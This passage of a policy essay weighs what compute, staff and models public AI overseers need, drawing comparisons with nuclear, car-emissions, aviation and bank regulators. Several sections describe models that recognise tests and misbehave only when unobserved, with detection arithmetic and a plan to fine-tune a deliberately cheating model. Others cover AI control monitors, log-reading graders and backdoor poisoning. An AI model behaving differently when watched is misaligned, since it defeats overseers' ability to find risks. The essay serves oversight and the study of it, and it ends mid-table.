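None of the gigafactories exists yet. EuroHPC set bidding deadlines of 3 December 2026 for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones, as TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports. EuroHPC expects the sites to open within 18 months of choosing the winners. If it chooses the winners by the middle of 2027, all the sites should be open by the end of 2028.

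A gigafactory could considerably increase the computing power available to public bodies. The German research ministry has described gigafactories as data centres with more than 100,000 AI processors. If a site had 100,000 B300 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and averaged 20% of that peak, it would deliver about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take a little over four months. Officials say public money will not exceed 35% of the investment. If the public buyers got 35% of the computing hours, the same run would take them about a year.

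Hardly any oversight task needs that much. A hundredth of one site would be 1,000 chips, which could repeat 1% of a frontier run in about four months, or train dozens of small models in a few days. The intended users include public authorities, so the Commission could buy such a share for the EU AI Office without owning a machine, but it has not announced any plan to do so. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". An operator that needs paying customers has little reason to offer an overseer computing time unless a contract requires it.

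### Owning or renting

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the total cost of Isambard-AI at over £300 million, including power and staff, for five or six years of service. If the machine were busy the whole time, a GPU-hour would cost about £1.05 to £1.26 ($1.40 to $1.67), which is less than the assumed rental price of $2. But the owner also pays for idle chips, so owning is cheaper than renting only if the machine is busy more than about 70% to 84% of the time.

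A national machine with a long queue can stay that busy, but one used only by an overseer probably can't, because oversight work comes in bursts. If UK AISI owned a machine like Isambard-AI and used it 30% of the time, each useful hour would cost around $5. Sharing the machine with scientists and start-ups makes ownership affordable, and an overseer with a reserved share doesn't have to pay for all of it.

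Renting also gives an overseer newer chips and lets it use thousands of them for a week. UK AISI could spend £10 million a year, a sixth of its current budget, to rent about 6.6 million GPU-hours, or a seventh of Isambard-AI's annual total. It appears to use some cloud capacity already, since in July 2026 it described an exercise in which frontier models searched its own research platform for cloud misconfigurations.

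The biggest cloud companies are not neutral, however. Google develops frontier models, Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. They are also American, and the order that cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 in June shows how quickly the US government can restrict an American company's services. It has not restricted cloud services for British users, but an overseer that depended entirely on one American provider would be taking a risk. Renting from a European provider such as Nscale, a British company in one of the gigafactory consortia, would reduce that risk. A machine in Bristol is safer still, since it would keep running during a dispute.

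An overseer would probably do best with a guaranteed share of an owned machine for steady research and sensitive material, and rented capacity for sudden peaks. The British government has chosen roughly this mix for AIRR as a whole.

### How independent is a public machine?

Every programme described here depends on companies with a stake in AI. Nvidia, which made Isambard-AI's chips, also sells chips to the big developers and has invested in some of them. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

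This is a smaller problem for oversight than it may seem. A chip maker has no say over which experiments UK AISI runs on a machine it has already delivered, and cannot easily influence the results. The risk comes at the next purchase, when the chip maker could charge more, serve other customers first, or lose its export licence. A developer that supplies a closed model can disrupt a test while it is running, by withdrawing the model or hiding the model's reasoning.

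The purpose of the programmes is a more serious concern. AIRR is officially part of the British government's "growth agenda", and applicants must aim to benefit the United Kingdom. The roadmap describes the Sovereign AI Unit's partnerships with Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer, as a way to gain a British "stake" in frontier AI. So the ministry that decides how much computing time UK AISI gets also wants good relations with a company that UK AISI tests. Nobody has reported that DSIT has used computing time to pressure the institute. A published minimum share would make such pressure harder and let outsiders see if the share fell.

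An overseer also can't use public chips to test a closed model if the developer won't let the weights leave its own servers. The developer would have good reason to keep them off Isambard-AI. The machine's designers planned for state-sponsored hackers and corporate spies, but thousands of people use it, and an unreleased frontier model would be a far more attractive target than most academic data. For most capability tests the refusal doesn't matter, because the overseer can query the model on the developer's servers.

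An overseer that wants to repeat part of a training run without trusting the developer's computers would do much better with Shavit's proposed trusted cluster, which has no outside connection, than with a shared supercomputer. The cluster need not be large. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights and the values used to adjust them. A model with one trillion parameters therefore needs about 16 terabytes, equal to the fast memory of 167 GH200 chips, plus some room for the calculations. At Isambard-AI's average hardware cost of about £37,000 per chip, 250 chips would cost about £9 million. Bristol's team had the first 168 chips of Isambard-AI running two weeks after the building arrived in parts, so construction could be quick, but getting a developer to bring its weights to the cluster would probably take longer.

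## Staff: whether people must build models in order to judge them

In the training experiments described so far, UK AISI usually relied on a partner to do the pretraining. To run such experiments itself, an overseer needs people who know how to do them, and most of those people work for developers. Some supporters of state-built models therefore make staffing their main argument. They think people learn to judge models by building them, and that the best engineers won't work anywhere that doesn't build models.

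### What people learn by training models

Economists distinguish knowledge that can be written in manuals from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper that isn't about regulators, describes how people learn tacit knowledge by working alongside more experienced colleagues. People usually need tacit knowledge even to interpret written instructions properly.

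If much of the knowledge that matters in training a model is tacit, staff who have only read about training will struggle to tell whether a developer's explanation is sound or merely convenient. Staff who learned to train models at a company will eventually struggle too, as their knowledge goes out of date.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on hacking exercises, sees no improvement, and concludes that the model has no hidden hacking skill. Someone experienced in fine-tuning would ask about the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training moves the weights. A rate that is too low changes almost nothing, and one that is too high breaks the model. They would also ask whether the same set-up could teach the model a harmless skill. If it couldn't, the overseer can conclude very little from the failure on hacking. A person who had only read about fine-tuning might ask the same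 questions, but would be less likely to notice an implausible answer.

An overseer's staff can learn all of this at level 4, by fine-tuning open-weight models. Other lessons require scale, such as what goes wrong when tens of thousands of chips run together for months. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering their own model, warns that design choices can be costly for a team that has never trained a large one. This inexperience is mostly a problem for a government that wants to build a model. A tester would need experience with large training runs more rarely, for example to judge whether a hardware fault really caused a strange jump in a developer's training records.

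### Who joined UK AISI

UK AISI is a good test of the claim that strong engineers avoid bodies that don't build frontier models. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had 14 researchers in 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

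Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join, The Indian Express reports. Researchers at the top of the market with competing offers have commanded packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for moving. He worried that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, which made it important for governments to understand the risks. He also thought too few people were working on coordination between developers and society, and that he would have more impact on that problem than on a company's safety team. The move was a relief too, because he had felt uneasy that safety work inside companies also speeds up AI. The institute's careers page, *Shape the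 UK's response to frontier AI*, offers early access to frontier models, "ample compute" and freedom from product pressure. Access to other people's models is evidently enough to attract some engineers.

When he left DeepMind, Irving expected to give up technical safety research, because he thought most of the work he cared about fitted better inside a developer. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he was leaving the institute, he called that "a bad take". For example, the institute began studying AI control (ways to limit the damage a model can do even if it tries to misbehave) before any developer had such defences, so one team simulated the defences and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. But Irving still thinks work requiring full-scale reinforcement learning, or full access to the internals of the most capable models, goes most smoothly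 inside a company.

Irving liked the institute and was helping it recruit his successor, so he is hardly neutral. The institute's staff also includes only people who were willing to join. Nobody has published how many candidates declined because they wanted to train frontier models, and those candidates may have had the most relevant experience.

The chance to build things doesn't guarantee recruits. The British government's Incubator for AI, which makes software for public services, had 46 employees in June 2025, although ministers had promised 70. Its average salary was £67,300, according to the technology site Fudzilla. The comparison is loose because the Incubator doesn't build frontier models, but it suggests that pay and mission matter too.

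An overseer's mission may also become less of an advantage in recruiting. Mint reports that at least two senior OpenAI employees resigned over values and principles after the company made a deal with the Pentagon, and that one of them joined Anthropic. A developer with a reputation for caution competes with overseers for the people least motivated by money, and it can also pay them far more.

### Fast hiring and short contracts

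*A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) disputes that governments can attract and keep leading AI experts just by writing "a bigger check". Slow hiring is another obstacle. Top AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British civil service jobs normally require fair and open competition, which takes much longer.

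The Commission, which enforces that rule, can make exceptions. For UK AISI it piloted "class approvals", which let the institute fill certain kinds of specialist job without asking permission for each person. The institute must give candidates technical and behavioural interviews, report whom it hires and stay within an agreed number of hires. The Commission later raised that number and extended class approvals to other organisations.

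The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 such appointments at the institute for April to September 2025. They include research engineers and software engineers on a pay band normally used for civil service directors. All 15 are temporary and approved for 24 months. For technical staff more generally, the institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary. Most offers total between £65,000 and £145,000, according to a copy of its adverts on Jobs Radar.

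No turnover rate for the institute appears to be public. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founders, left the civil service in August 2024, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. Irving and Yarin Gal, a former research director, have also left their posts. A few well-known departures don't show that turnover is high, but the contracts give some idea of what it could be. If all 100 technical staff left after two years, the institute would have to replace 50 people a year. (Some probably stay longer, so this is closer to a worst case.)

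High turnover is expensive, but it keeps staff knowledge more current. If everyone came straight from a developer and stayed exactly two years, the average employee would have left industry one year ago. If they stayed ten years, the average would be five years. An overseer can therefore stay fairly up to date without training frontier models, as long as it can keep hiring from developers.

The American government pays more, but so do the companies it competes with for staff. Federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls a fraction of what industry pays even median AI talent. The American centre can also borrow staff from other agencies, though the think tank behind the best-known plan to expand the centre regards borrowing as a stopgap.

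### The $84 million plan

In May 2026 Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis estimated that the American testing centre needs at least $84 million a year, according to Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026). They listed the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre, worked out the staff each would need, and compared the result with UK AISI and other testing organisations. The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives this breakdown:

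| Purpose | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing | about $32 million |

The plan assumes 184 staff. Each costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200 and a share of the centre's running costs. That makes $64.4 million. IFP adds 10% for other overheads, and then 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% for computing:

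184 × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million.

Computing accounts for less than $6 million of this. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or less than 1% of the frontier run described earlier. IFP is therefore proposing an overseer that would be much more capable but still unable to train a frontier model. A minimal version that ran only basic evaluations would cost $26 million.

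The estimate uses the same salary for everyone. IFP admits that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, whom the centre would have to pay above the normal federal limit. If 30 senior people each cost $150,000 more than assumed, that would add $4.5 million before overheads, so the total isn't very sensitive to this. Whether $345,000 in salary would attract them is another matter. (It would also be well above the federal ceiling of around $250,000.)

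In a later report, IFP called the $84 million a minimum and argued that the centre's autonomy matters more than its size. It also wants the centre to place staff inside frontier companies, where they could watch large training runs and learn from the people doing them. This would answer much of the argument from tacit knowledge without requiring the government to build a model. But working alongside the people they are supposed to judge could make the staff less impartial.

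### Coming from a developer and going back

Staff hired from developers know where a model's problems are likely to be, but they may also have former colleagues at those companies, own shares in them or feel loyal to them. Shares are the easiest of these to deal with. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to manage. A tester on a 24-month contract has to think about the next job while still testing, and the companies under review are among the biggest employers in the field. Secondments sharpen the conflict because the employee already has a job to go back to. Britain's competition authority, for example, borrows lawyers for five to eight months from private firms whose clients may include companies that the authority investigates.

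In a British case from September 2026, Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, which funds research rather than overseeing AI companies. Anthropic also supplied ARIA with AI under a commercial licence, but said that Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with it. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the government had approved controls on the conflict, but the arrangement collapsed within five days of reaching Parliament. The case shows how quickly such a move can damage a public body's credibility, but not whether it changed any decision.

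Studies of other fields have found effects in both directions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other likely employers.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tracked the careers of 336 lawyers at the American securities regulator who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, which fits the idea that they were showing off their skill. The study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

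Both patterns could occur in AI oversight. A tester who finds a dramatic jailbreak impresses future employers, including the company whose model it was, so the prospect of a job there may well encourage hard work. The danger is greater when someone must decide whether an ambiguous result is worrying enough to delay a release, because leniency is much harder to spot and the developer could remember who was helpful. An overseer could give those decisions to permanent staff and have people on short contracts attack the models.

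### AI tools made by the companies under review

Even an overseer whose staff had no ties to developers could depend on them for tools. The Institute for Progress points out that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see how it reached an answer. Long agent tests produce far more text. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Much of that was probably the model rereading its earlier steps, but even if only a tenth was new, one run would contain about 5.5 million words of new text. A person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need nine weeks to read one run and more than two years to read twelve.

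Overseers therefore increasingly use AI models to read logs, grade answers and write new tests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI governance will require the "aggressive and creative adoption" of frontier AI. The most capable of these models come from the companies that overseers examine.

The overseer could get the best available model for reading a developer's logs by using a rival's, such as Anthropic's to read the logs of an OpenAI model. But OpenAI would have good reason to object if its unreleased model's reasoning went to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could also see the overseer's tests. A contract can forbid Anthropic to train on them, but the overseer would find a breach hard to detect.

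Using the tested company's own model avoids sending secrets to a competitor but raises doubts about the grading. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often pick out their own summaries, and that the better they did so, the more strongly they preferred them. The study used much older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. A grader trained the same way as the tested model may also overlook the same kinds of misconduct.

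Any closed model can change or become unavailable. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* warns that countries relying on American technology may face a licensing regime in which access "can be abruptly revoked". American agencies face a similar risk. After talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in early 2026, the Trump administration declared the company a supply-chain risk. An American overseer that had built its log reader on Claude might have had to replace it. Closed models may also refuse to grade answers about weapons.

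An open-weight model solves most of these problems. The overseer can run it on its own chips, keep the logs private, train away the refusals and use exactly the same version for years, so that grades are comparable from year to year. But open-weight models are less capable. On cyber tasks they trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute. Reading a log of a task is often easier than doing the task, however, so a model that could never break into a network may still detect that another one copied a password from a file it wasn't supposed to open. The overseer also has to consider whether someone planted a backdoor in the model, since 250 documents were enough to create one in the poisoning study.

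An overseer that trains a model from scratch knows what went into the training data. A small model may be good enough for a narrow job, such as flagging every run in which an agent contacted an outside address. A general-purpose model as capable as the best commercial ones would require level 6, where the final training run alone costs around $700 million, and the overseer would have to replace the model every few months to keep up.

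The overseer can test whichever model reads the logs by planting known cases of cheating in them. If the model finds all of 60 randomly chosen cases, the overseer can be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of cases of that kind. The overseer can also have models from different developers read the same logs, and have a person review the cases where they disagree. Neither check would reveal a kind of cheating that nobody thought to plant and that every model misses, so experienced staff still need to read some logs themselves.

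## How regulators of cars, reactors, aircraft and banks test without building

Regulators in older industries also judge products that other people designed and understand better. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs no power stations, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes no cars, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes no airliners, and the Federal Reserve doesn't compete with the commercial banks it supervises. Each has its own way of checking what companies tell it, and inquiries into two serious failures show where such checks don't work.

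### Reactor safety calculations

A company that wants to use a new reactor fuel has to show that the fuel would stay within safety limits even in an accident. For example, if a reactor loses its cooling water, the metal cladding around the fuel must not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The company simulates the accident on a computer because it can't drain a working reactor to test this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can then repeat the calculation with its own software. This is part of the NRC's confirmatory research, the experiments and analyses it uses to check safety claims for itself.

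The NRC has developed programs for each part of the problem, according to its *Independent Confirmatory Calculations*. FAST calculates how fuel and cladding heat up and deform, TRACE calculates how water and heat move through the reactor, and MELCOR simulates how a severe accident unfolds. SCALE and PARCS model the behaviour of neutrons, and PARCS supplies TRACE with the reactor's power during an accident. Staff can also change one assumption at a time to see which matter most, then focus their review on those. According to NRC's *Computer Codes*, the programs also help staff review the companies' own software.

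The NRC owns this software but gets much of the data from others. New "accident-tolerant" fuels have a shorter experimental record than ordinary fuel, so simulations of them are less certain. To fill the gap, the NRC is working with the Department of Energy, an industry research institute and the fuel makers. It is checking how MELCOR models one new cladding against experiments led by a German laboratory. Foreign regulators help too. *TRACE VVER-440/V-213 Model Cross-Code Validation* (Iegan, Vorobyov and colleagues, 2021) tests TRACE on a Soviet-designed reactor under an exchange programme between the NRC and Ukraine's nuclear inspectorate.

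If a fuel maker supplied wrong measurements, the company's calculation and the NRC's could contain the same error. The NRC's research office can guard against this by running its own confirmatory experiments, which *Research Activities FY 2015–FY 2017* (NRC, 2016) lists among the office's duties.

It is hard to tell how much these programs improve safety. The NRC says they have successfully supported its decisions for decades, but it gives no example of a confirmatory calculation that overturned a company's result. Companies may simply be more careful because they know the NRC might check their work. The NRC is therefore good evidence that a regulator can develop deep expertise without making the product, but weaker evidence that the expertise changes decisions.

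### Crash tests and the Volkswagen fraud

According to ABC News, the American road-safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the results and uses them to set national standards. Such a test would be hard to cheat with software, because the crash does the same damage whether or not anyone is measuring it. Exhaust emissions are easier to fake because software controls how the engine cleans its exhaust.

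The EPA tests car emissions at a laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes the process. A car drives on rollers that imitate the resistance of a road while instruments analyse its exhaust. The manufacturer runs the required tests first and submits the results. The EPA then repeats some of them, choosing cars partly at random and partly by risk, before it allows the model to be sold. Federal regulations specify the procedure in detail, including how fast the car must accelerate and brake throughout the 1,874-second basic city test.

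Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised laboratory emissions tests. It switched the emission controls fully on during the tests and turned down key parts of them in normal driving, when some of the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. The EPA learned of this from outsiders, after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University in 2014 to measure the emissions of diesel cars in use. The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and by January 2017 the company faced $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties.

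The EPA told its inspector general that it had missed the fraud because diesels were a tiny part of the car market, Volkswagen had hidden the software, and the agency's laboratory had relied entirely on the standard tests. Outside experts agreed that there had been no clear warning sign. But the EPA had known about this kind of cheating for decades. It had brought a case against Volkswagen in 1974 for failing to disclose two devices that altered emission controls, and another against General Motors in 1995 that covered 470,000 Cadillacs and other cars.

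The laboratory had skilled staff and accurate instruments, but it tested cars under conditions that the manufacturer could predict. The university team, which didn't make cars either, found the problem because it tested them under different conditions.

The EPA fixed this without learning to build engines. It varied the standard tests, invented new ones and tested cars on the road with portable instruments. It also warned manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet. The new methods led it to accuse Fiat Chrysler in January 2017 of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The inspector general later judged that the EPA's controls gave reasonable assurance of catching such fraud.

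### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Employees of the manufacturer do some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, under a programme that Congress mandated, according to Good Morning America.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, gives these details and blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing's engineering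 and management.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who oversees the FAA, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the programme under which Boeing employees work on the FAA's behalf did not ensure that they were independent enough. The FAA engineers who supervised them struggled to balance this with their own certification work. The FAA's Boeing office had only 47 people, according to World of Aviation.

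More expertise would have helped only if the FAA had used it. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that House investigators found the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Running its own tests did not guarantee independent results either. After the crashes, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and the Senate Commerce Committee's investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

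A panel of outside safety experts was less critical. It called for changes but considered the certification process effective and opposed ending the use of manufacturers' employees in it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The panel and the critics may both be right, because a process can have an excellent record over thousands of components and still fail badly on one that nobody independent has examined closely.

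FAA engineers who had designed airliners might have been quicker to distrust a system that relied on one sensor. But they would still have needed to see how the final version of MCAS worked and what Boeing assumed about it. The AI equivalent is mostly level 1 work. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would face a similar independence problem, especially if developers chose and paid them.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

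Once a year the Federal Reserve (the Fed) invents a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. The test covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, 2026). The estimated losses help determine how much capital a bank must hold as a buffer. Banks have their own models for such estimates, but the Fed uses models it built itself, so a bank can't shrink its buffer by choosing an optimistic model. The Fed still relies on the banks for the details of their loans and investments.

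Michael Barr, a Fed governor who used to run its bank supervision, says the Fed didn't have enough skilled staff during the 2007–09 crisis to identify and understand problems quickly. He said this in 2026, when about a third of the jobs for bank regulators at the Fed's Washington headquarters were under threat, according to Reuters' *M. Barr, de la Fed, craint que les changements réglementaires* (2026).

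The Fed's independent models could cost a bank billions of dollars, yet the bank couldn't examine them fully. Banking groups sued in December 2024. They argued that the Fed was breaking administrative law and denying them due process, and that flaws in the models made capital requirements volatile, according to a statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) invited the public to comment on the models. Stephen Miran, a Fed governor who supported this, said the stress test had not yet faced "the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment will provide", as American Banker reports.

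Critics feared that banks would game the Federal Reserve's stress test models if they were published, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. If a published model underestimates the losses on one type of loan, a bank can make more of those loans and look safer than it is.

The Fed kept the existing buffers through 2027 while it collected comments (FindKnowDo, *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*), so the 2026 test did not affect them. Its board approved the new rules six to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now ask every year for comments on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results.

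The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Simple arithmetic shows why. If x₃ is a bank's latest result and x₂ and x₁ are the two before it, the averaged result changes by

(x₃ + x₂) ÷ 2 − (x₂ + x₁) ÷ 2 = (x₃ − x₁) ÷ 2.

If the results vary at random around a steady level, this is typically half the size of the change from x₂ to x₃. But when a bank really does become riskier, only half of the increase shows up in the first year.

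Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the new rules would significantly weaken the test and leave the Fed relying on one that lacked credibility. The banking groups dropped their lawsuit in December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). It is too early to know whether banks will exploit what they learn, since the first test under the new rules takes place in 2027.

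AI regulators can expect the same argument. UK AISI can keep its cyber ranges private because it can't punish anyone for failing them. If the EU AI Office fined a developer based on a secret test, the developer would probably demand in court to see the test, and could then train its next model to pass it. The EPA's approach to road tests suggests a compromise in which an overseer could publish what it measures and the range of conditions it may use, but keep the specific test secret until after running it.

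### Would building the product have helped?

All four regulators can independently check at least some of a company's claims, and none of them makes the product. But four well-known American agencies are a small sample, and governments sometimes enter the business themselves. Public electricity producers have served as a benchmark for private ones, and the National Security Agency both carries out cyberattacks and helps defend against them.

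The EPA missed Volkswagen's fraud because its tests were predictable, a problem that building its own cars would not have solved. The FAA misunderstood MCAS because the system received too little independent scrutiny, and building aircraft would have done little to change that.

Supporters of state-built AI could answer that older regulators have an advantage that AI overseers lack. Reactor physics and engine design are mature subjects that universities have taught for generations, and the NRC can also draw on the Department of Energy's own research on reactors and fuel. Much of the knowledge about training frontier models, however, exists only inside a few companies. This is a good reason for a government to support some model training outside those companies, but a university or public laboratory could do that work, and it need not be at frontier scale.

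The NRC and the Fed also build simulations of the products they regulate. The closest equivalent in AI is to train small models and use them to predict how large ones will behave. This is a much weaker tool, because the NRC's simulations rely on physical laws that are the same in every reactor, and nobody has found comparable laws for the behaviour of AI models. However, an AI overseer with access can run the real product thousands of times, while the NRC can't test a meltdown in a real power station.

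### Where AI differs

AI models change far faster than the products above. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The Fed took more than ten months to turn its proposal on stress tests into final rules. OpenAI went from the limited release of GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than five months. If an AI regulator took as long as the Fed to revise a test, developers would already have replaced the models the revision was meant for.

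Frequent updates also make it hard to say when a product is new. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models, and his recommendation to update the rule remains open. AI developers release new versions far more often, and a large change in ability can come with only a small change of name, as with the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. An overseer needs a rule for when an update requires a new test, and the developer's version number is a poor guide.

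AI testing also lacks settled standards. When the EPA repeats a manufacturer's test, both sides measure the same gases under the same conditions, so a large difference means something is wrong. Two AI testers may use different token limits and tools, or even define "hardened" differently, as OpenAI and Irregular apparently did. An overseer can't confirm a developer's result unless the developer reports exactly how it ran the test.

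Standards can develop over time. The EPA had one emissions test in 1972 and has five today. But Volkswagen could cheat because the tests were standard, and an AI developer can train a model on any set of questions it knows in advance. Standardising how testers run and report evaluations would be safer than standardising their contents.

The Volkswagen case is most relevant to AI because some models also recognise tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but a model might learn to behave better under observation without anyone intending it. Almost any detail could reveal the test to the model, such as an implausible company name or a network with no other users.

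Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the runs it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it never recognises a test, 59 runs give the testers a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it will misbehave in only 0.5% of test runs, and the testers will need about 600 for the same chance. If it recognises every test, as Volkswagen's software did with the standard emissions tests, the testers won't see the misbehaviour however many runs they do.

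The EPA responded by testing cars on real roads. The closest equivalent in AI is to study records of how a model behaves in actual use, but the developer holds those records, and many contain customers' private information. An overseer could also test a model on the open internet, but UK AISI's incident in July shows that this can harm people who never agreed to take part.

Outside researchers are also less likely to catch what an AI regulator misses. West Virginia University didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test cars that were already on the road. Researchers can likewise test a released AI model without the developer's permission, but only at level 2. Official test results would at least give them a comparison for their own, but ABC News reports that the American testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

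An AI overseer has some advantages over the EPA. It can run identical copies of a model, change one detail of the scenario and see whether the model behaves differently. With deeper access, it can also search the model's reasoning and internals for signs that the model has detected the test. To find out whether these methods work, the overseer needs a model known to cheat. It can make one by fine-tuning an open-weight model to behave well only when it detects a test, then asking a second team to expose it. This is level 4 work. A method that catches deliberately planted cheating may still miss cheating that arose on its own in a frontier model, so the overseer would also have to keep testing its methods on developers' newest models.

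## Publicly built models as a yardstick for private developers

An AI company that opposes a new safeguard may say that it would make the model slower or much more expensive to run. An overseer can't easily check this because only the company knows its true costs. Regulators of electricity and health care have the same problem. They can judge each company by what others spend, or the government can run its own provider and publish its costs. The second approach would give the state a reason to build AI models, though not necessarily frontier models.

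### How yardstick competition works

A regulator that sets a monopoly's price often starts from the company's own costs. This gives the company little reason to economise, because when its costs fall, its price falls too. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms instead. If there are N firms and cⱼ is firm j's cost per unit, firm i receives

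pᵢ = (sum of cⱼ over all the other firms) ÷ (N − 1).

Suppose three firms have costs of $9, $10 and $11 per unit. The $11 firm receives the average of the other two firms' costs, $9.50, and loses $1.50 on each unit. If it cuts its cost to $10, it still receives $9.50, so its loss shrinks to 50 cents. It keeps everything it saves because the amount it receives doesn't depend on its own cost.

Cutting costs also takes money, for research or new equipment. The regulator therefore pays each firm a lump sum, Tᵢ, equal to what the others spent on this on average. If firm i sells q units and has to spend R(cᵢ) to bring its unit cost down to cᵢ, its profit is

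(pᵢ − cᵢ) × q − R(cᵢ) + Tᵢ.

The firm can't influence its price pᵢ or lump sum Tᵢ, so it keeps spending on R until another dollar would save only a dollar in production. That is also the right level for society, because any further spending would cost more than it saved. If the firms are identical, they all end up with the same cost, and the price and lump sum exactly cover what each one spends.

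The scheme needs comparable firms, although Shleifer extends it to firms whose differences the regulator can observe and adjust for. He notes that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, used a very similar scheme when it paid hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis group rather than the hospital's own bill. The firms must not collude, because they could all raise their prices by inflating their costs together. The regulator must also be credible when it says it will let inefficient firms lose money, because if it rescues one that complains, the others will learn to complain too.

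### Two developers and a public builder

AI overseers don't set prices, but governments buy AI services. Suppose a government buys from two developers and agrees to pay the extra running cost of a safeguard. Developer A says the safeguard adds 6% to its running costs, and developer B says 8%. A public builder adds the same safeguard to its own model and measures a 2% increase.

| Developer | Its own claim | Allowance using only the other developer | Allowance using the public builder too |
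|---|---|---|---|
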